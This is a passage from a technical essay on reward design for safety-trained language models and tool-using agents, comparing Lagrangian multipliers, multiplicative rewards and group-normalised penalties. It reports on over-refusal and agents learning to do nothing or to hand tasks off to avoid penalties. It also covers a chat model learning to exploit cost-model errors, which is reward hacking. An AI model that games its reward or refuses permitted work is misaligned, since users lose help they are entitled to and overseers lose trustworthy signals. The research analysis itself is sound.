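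The switch has gaps at both ends. For a tagged prompt, helpfulness counts for nothing, so a flat refusal earns as much as a useful answer with the same safety score. For an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a safe but useless refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns only 0.05. The model would then do better by being unsafe. (Meta rescaled the rewards before training, but this kept their order.)

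### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. One of them, o3, gave full technical details on igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request sounded neutral, and refused when the same request sounded more suspicious. The new method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. Its reward is

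reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A fully compliant answer has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and milder violations fall in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

Take four possible answers to a request that has both legitimate and dangerous uses (the scores are invented):

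| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance without dangerous details | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with some risky details | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product equals h − h(1 − s), so it subtracts a penalty that grows with both the severity of the violation and the helpfulness of the answer. Unlike with a fixed λ, no amount of helpfulness can offset a severe violation, and multiplying all helpfulness scores by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. A flat refusal receives little reward, which encourages the model to find a safe partial answer.

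A large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a mild violation. If general guidance scored only 0.4 for helpfulness, the answer with some risky details would receive a higher reward, 0.45 compared with 0.40. If the safety grader misclassified 20% of full instructions as safe, full instructions would receive an average reward of 0.2, more than a flat refusal but far less than the 0.6 for general guidance. Rewarding partial help therefore gives the designer some protection against an unreliable grader.

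Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. People judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
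| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Automated graders scored answers to a wider set of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on requests with unclear intent and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also milder on a separate set of biological-risk prompts, where 14.7% of them could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

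In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. That scale gives a flat refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, so it favours the behaviour that the training rewarded. The human judgements are more independent, and they support safe-completion training over refusal training. But neither comparison included a model trained with an additive penalty or a multiplier, and neither can separate the effect of the product from the effect of grading severity or rewarding indirect help.

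### A multiplier depends on its cost model

The main objection to a Lagrange multiplier in a chat model is that it responds to harm as measured by a learned cost model. If the cost model reacts to alarming words, answering the question about the frozen program might raise the harm score by 8, as much as helping with the crime would. Refusing would then become worthwhile at λ = 0.5 for both requests. No λ, whether fixed by a designer or adjusted during training, could make the model answer the question about the program and refuse to help with the crime.

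A constant error in the harm scores also affects a multiplier, though not a fixed weight. If the cost model adds 2 points to every answer's harm score, the ranking of answers at a given λ stays the same. But the multiplier depends on how the average score compares with the budget, so the extra 2 points act like a budget 2 points stricter, and λ rises higher than the designer intended. If the scores are too low, λ falls while real harm continues.

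Pandit and colleagues report a severe error of this kind in the Safe RLHF cost model. On 1,000 labelled answers, it flagged all 534 unsafe ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, an overall accuracy of 58%. Their classifier, trained on the same data for this comparison, reached 97%. Yet Dai and colleagues had measured accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% for the cost models they trained. These results are hard to reconcile unless the model versions, score cut-offs or test data differed.

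The trained chat model's behaviour doesn't settle whether the cost model flags nearly every useful answer. Such a cost model should push λ up until the chat model refuses almost everything, but human judges found that the Safe RLHF model answered 221 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts appropriately. However, the cost model seems to have flagged refusals as well. In one example, it scored a refusal that called the requested act dangerous and unethical as unsafe. If it did flag refusals too, a higher λ would not have favoured them.

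Pandit and colleagues blame the training method. Five answers to a prompt give 10 pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can push a safe answer's score above zero just because other answers are safer. The formula that Dai and colleagues published doesn't seem to have this flaw, because it includes two label terms for every pair, or 20 for five answers. At a score of zero, each label term pushes a safe answer's score down with a force of one half, while a comparison with a lower-scoring answer pushes it up with less than that. If the labels and rankings are consistent, no safe answer in the training data should end up above zero, though the cost model could still misjudge new answers.

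The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Dai and colleagues found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less than their combination of rankings and labels did. Pandit and colleagues found the reverse. The teams trained their classifiers on different data, which probably matters more than the choice of formula.

Learned safety scores are least reliable in close cases. Meta's safety model matched people's choice of the better of two answers 94.3% of the time when they saw a significant difference, but only 55.3% when they saw a negligible one or were unsure. Over-refusal often depends on how borderline answers are scored, so average accuracy can overstate how well a cost model works where λ matters most. Some of the error also reflects disagreement among people. The crowdworkers who labelled data for Dai and colleagues agreed with one another on safety only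 66.5% of the time.

The drop to 2.45% harmful answers is the best evidence that a learned cost model can guide a multiplier well, because crowdworkers judged the answers. But that figure covers only the kinds of prompt that Dai and colleagues had collected. When the model trained with the same cost model and method answered prompts that Pandit and colleagues assembled, human judges found 36% of its answers unsafe. If the chat model learns to exploit an error in the cost model, measured harm also falls, and training lowers λ when it should raise it. A developer who relies on a multiplier therefore needs people to label new answers, including answers to new kinds of prompt.

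## Penalties for forbidden actions in tool-using language agents

A tool-using agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as running commands on a computer, changing a customer's booking or placing a phone call. Many violations, such as overwriting a file the agent never read, leave a record that a short program can check, so designers can often count them directly instead of relying on a learned cost model. But the usual way of training these agents changes what λ means.

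### How group-relative training rescales a penalty

In group-relative training, the agent attempts the same task several times. The training program scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the learning signal, which makes the actions in that attempt more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. The best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

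Suppose the agent makes four attempts, and a success adds 1 point to the score while a violation subtracts λ. If all four attempts fail and one breaks a rule, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −λ. The average is −λ/4, so the violating attempt is 3λ/4 below average and the others are λ/4 above it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.433λ, cancels λ. The violating attempt gets a signal of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1.

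The size of λ matters again once some attempts succeed. Here are the signals when two attempts fail cleanly, one succeeds cleanly and one succeeds by breaking a rule:

| λ | Clean success | Success with a violation | Each clean failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +1.01 | +0.99 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.74 | −1.72 | +0.49 |

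At λ = 0.01, the violation has almost no effect on the training signal. At λ = 10, the violator's signal is about as low as it can go in a group of four, so raising λ further adds almost no deterrence. A larger λ mostly shrinks the gap between the signals for succeeding and for failing without a violation, from 2.01 at λ = 0.01 to 0.25 at λ = 10. At λ = 10, training also reinforces the failed attempts, because they broke no rule.

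*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. The walking-robot researchers handled a similar problem by raising their penalties slowly from zero. With group normalisation, a slow increase wouldn't soften the penalty in groups where every attempt fails, because any λ above zero has its full effect there. In those groups, doing nothing would earn the same +0.58 as an honest failed attempt. A small λ therefore acts mainly on tasks the agent can't yet do, which is where it is most likely to learn to do nothing.

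If all four attempts break the rule once, they lose the same amount, so the penalty has no effect however large it is. The signal also depends on group size. A lone violator among n failed attempts gets −√(n − 1), which is −1.73 for four attempts and −3.87 for sixteen.

Some versions of the method skip the division by the standard deviation. The lone violator's signal is then −0.0075 at λ = 0.01 and −0.75 at λ = 1, so it grows in proportion to λ. A designer who copies a λ from a published study needs to know which version the study used.

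### Separate signals for the outcome and the penalty

Li and Shi's *RLVP*, the July 2026 preprint that named the inaction trap, normalises the outcome and the penalty separately. In the group above, the outcome signals would be +1 for the two successes and −1 for the two failures, and the penalty signals would be −1.73 for the success with a violation and +0.58 for the other three. If the two signals are added, the clean success gets +1.58, the clean failures get −0.42 and the success with a violation gets −0.73, whatever the value of λ.

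The designer still has to choose a number, which is now the weight of the penalty signal relative to the outcome signal. In this group, a success with a violation ranks above a failure without one only if that weight is below about 0.87.

Li and Shi attach the penalty to the action that broke the rule instead of spreading it over the whole attempt. They also reward the corresponding compliant action, such as reading a file before overwriting it. In an ablation on chained file operations, combining these penalties and rewards into one total score doubled the number of episodes the agent needed to learn the task.

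Li and Shi's main test of harm reduction used a model with 4 billion parameters on TerminalBench, a set of system administration tasks. The agent averaged 0.66 violations per episode with their method, compared with 3.71 when trained on the outcome alone. Productive actions rose from about 4 to 13 per episode, so the agent wasn't avoiding violations by doing less. But success was very low with either method, so the penalty had little task performance to damage. They list this as a limitation.

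A second experiment, on repairing software bugs, has the same weakness. An 8-billion-parameter agent fixed essentially no bugs under either reward. Trained on the outcome alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the penalties and credits, it ended at 6.5 in one seed and 11.4 in the other. Li and Shi concede that the credit directly causes part of this rise, because it rewards running tests and making edits. They consider the drop in penalised behaviour better evidence, though a credit for running tests would presumably reduce untested edits too.

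All of this is preliminary. The preprint has ties to Pine AI, a company whose assistant makes phone calls for its users. The largest model has 30 billion parameters, most results come from two to five seeds, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text under the researchers' direction. Li and Shi acknowledge that such training is noisy. In one pilot run, their method learned 2.4 times as fast as outcome-only training, but when they repeated the identical configuration, it was slower.

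### Four rules for penalties and the evidence for each

Li and Shi recommend penalising only actions that a program can verify and that don't themselves decide success. They also recommend keeping the outcome reward alongside the penalty, pairing each penalty with a credit, and choosing targets that the agent tries and can't game. Some of these rules are better supported than others.

Keeping the outcome reward has the clearest support, which comes from the inaction-trap sweep. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Three runs used only a penalty for each rejected step, and all three collapsed. The sweep varied the kind of reward, not the size of the penalty. With group normalisation, a different size would probably have made no difference, because λ cancels when the penalty is the only term in the score.

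Adding a credit for progress towards the proof let one of the three seeds reach full success, but the other two still collapsed. No seed collapsed under three rewards that had no penalty. However, rejected steps are a normal part of searching for a proof, so penalising them came close to penalising effort. A penalty on an act the agent can easily avoid, like killing a cow in Craftax, should be much less dangerous.

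The evidence for the credit is weaker. In Li and Shi's ablations, removing it slowed learning and made compliance less stable, but the theorem-proving result shows that it doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Li and Shi also suggest fading out the penalties and credits once the agent complies, partly because leaving them on led to bloated, over-compliant episodes. Fading out the penalties seems risky for ethical rules. If a violation raises the chance of success, as Li and Shi say it often does, further training with λ at zero rewards the agent for violating the rule again.

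Their advice to penalise outcome-neutral actions fits poorly with their own experiment on airline customer service. Within a few training rounds, generic rules, such as confirming before a call that changes something, led a 4-billion-parameter agent to stop making those calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, did not have this effect, because a correct modification needs the lookup anyway. But no set of rules beat training on the outcome alone. Over 20 rounds, training reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 for the outcome-only agent and from 0.10 to 0.35 for an agent with rules about fares and payment methods.

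Most ethical rules are more like the generic rules than the lookup rule, because an agent can usually finish the job without obeying them. TerminalBench is the counterexample, but its success rate was too low to fall much, so the result is inconclusive.

To test whether the penalty needs a verifiable target, Li and Shi replaced the program that detected violations with a self-critic, the agent's own judgement of its behaviour. On customer-service tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the agent averaged 0.38 violations per episode with the program and 0.94 with the self-critic. The self-critic missed no violations and only about 6% of its flags were wrong, but Li and Shi attribute its worse result to those false alarms. Their results don't support their claim that the program was decisive on every seed. Task success was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one seed at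 full success and two at zero would give. The spread in violations also implies that one seed trained with the program ended near 1 per episode, no better than the self-critic.

Group normalisation makes false alarms a bigger problem than their frequency suggests. If a detector wrongly flags 6% of clean attempts, about one in five groups of four clean attempts contains at least one false alarm, and a lone false alarm gets the same normalised score, −1.73, as a lone real violation. As the agent becomes more compliant, false alarms make up a growing share of the penalties.

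An experiment by Li and Shi supports the last part of the advice, that the agent must sometimes try the compliant action. Their task required the agent to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write reported success but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions stated the rule, so the credit for reading it never applied. Every method that relied on reward alone ended at zero success. A single demonstration of the right sequence raised success on new tasks to 100%, which no choice of λ could have done.

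### When a fixed penalty pays for doing nothing

*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive weights for limiting three quantities in customer-service agents: tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, hand-offs to a human, and the length of the agent's standing instructions. None of these is an ethical violation, but counting hand-offs is useful because an agent can avoid a task by passing it on.

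Their adaptive method doesn't train the agent. A language model repeatedly rewrites the agent's instructions, and each limit has its own multiplier. In the version shown here, the rewriting model also learns from the results. For comparison, they trained the agent itself by GRPO with fixed weights. The loose setting deducts 1 point for every 100% of excess tool calls and 2.5 points per hand-off, and the strict setting deducts 2 and 4. Completing the task earns 1 point. These are the shares of test tasks that agents based on Qwen3-32B completed:

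| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, untrained | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| Fixed weights, loose | 15% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Fixed weights, strict | 0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Adaptive weights, two rewrites | 25% | 37.5% | 30% |

The untrained agent exceeded the tool-call limit in all three domains, and the other three agents stayed within every limit. The test sets have only 20 to 40 tasks, so the 2.5% corresponds to one completed task.

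The formula for the fixed-weight reward explains much of this. It subtracts the limit from each cost, which doesn't affect the ranking, as in the Lagrangian. It also rewards an agent for making fewer tool calls than the reference number. An agent that does nothing makes no calls, so it is 100% below the reference and earns 2 points in the strict setting. An agent that completes the task with exactly the reference number of calls earns only 1 point. In the loose setting, the two agents tie.

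The trained agents didn't go that far, but the strict telecom agent made 17% fewer calls than the reference solutions and completed almost no tasks. The published averages imply that it still outscores the adaptive agent by about 1.8 points under the strict reward, so the reward weights favor its behavior despite this failure.

The strict airline agent looks more like it got stuck during learning. It completed none of the 20 tasks, with 95% excess tool calls and no hand-offs. The adaptive agent completed five, with 92% excess and no hand-offs. It did at least as well on everything the strict reward measures, so no choice of weights would make the strict agent's behaviour better.

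A smaller agent, based on Qwen3-8B, reduced its penalties in another way. With strict penalties on the airline tasks, its excess tool calls fell from 187% to 3%, while its hand-offs rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per conversation. The extra hand-offs lowered its reward by 2 points, but making fewer excess calls raised it by about 3.7, more than the agent could gain by completing the task.

A multiplier stops rewarding idleness once it falls to zero. A hinge penalty with a fixed weight would never reward idleness, but Dong and colleagues didn't test one. They also tried only two fixed settings, and their comparison was between training an agent and rewriting its instructions. The results show that these fixed penalties were badly designed for the job, but they are much weaker evidence about fixed weights in general.

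Their comparison of methods that all rewrite instructions is fairer. Across three domains and two task models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, two methods with every weight fixed at 1 each met all the limits in one of six cases, while the adaptive method met them in all six. But a variant with the same adaptive weights and a different rule for choosing which instructions to rewrite met them in only three, so the search procedure evidently also matters a great deal. Some margins were tiny. On the airline tasks with GPT-5-mini, excess tool calls were 104.9% against a limit of 105%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

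The multipliers also needed tuning. Only one of four step sizes met the limits in both the airline and telecom domains, compared with 15 out of 20 in Ramirez and colleagues' classifier experiment. When moderate noise was added to the measured costs, the airline and telecom agents each exceeded a limit, but the retail agent stayed within its limits.

Dong and colleagues also tightened the airline limit on excess tool calls. The multiplier ended at 1 with a limit of 200% and at 2.5 with a limit of 100%. At 50% it hit its cap of 10, yet the agent still made 92% more calls than the reference, and hand-offs reached 0.95 per conversation, nearly three times the usual limit of 0.35. A multiplier stuck at its cap is a sign that the search has found no acceptable behaviour. A designer who watches only excess tool calls would miss the rise in hand-offs.

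### Giving avoidance its own measure

One remedy is to set a separate limit on avoidance. In a separate experiment on a chat assistant, Dong and colleagues set limits of 5% on answering harmful requests and 12% on refusing harmless ones. With the original instructions, the wrongful refusal rate was 17.2%. The adaptive method cut this to 7.8% with no harmful requests answered, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 93.0% to 89.8%. A competing method with fixed weights exceeded the refusal limit at 12.5%, but only by one of the 128 test requests.

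A tool-using agent may have a low completion rate because it is unable to do the tasks or because it is unwilling to risk a violation. *AgentBoundary* (2026) therefore reports task success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal separately. It counts a failure as over-refusal only if the record of the attempt shows that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted. It counts a forbidden side effect as unsafe even if the agent only proposed it. Scoring the strict airline agent this way would help show whether its 20 failures came from caution or incompetence.

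Another approach replaces the fixed penalty for a violation with a comparison. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge model compares whole attempts from the same group and awards each up to 3 points for safe and appropriate conduct. The judge can score an early refusal higher than abandoning a task halfway, and safe use of a tool higher than unsafe progress, without anyone having to set a penalty for each act. But the total reward still implicitly weighs conduct against length. It deducts a point for every 400 tokens (word fragments) by which a turn exceeds 400, so a single 1,600-token turn loses 3 points, as much as the difference between the best and worst conduct.
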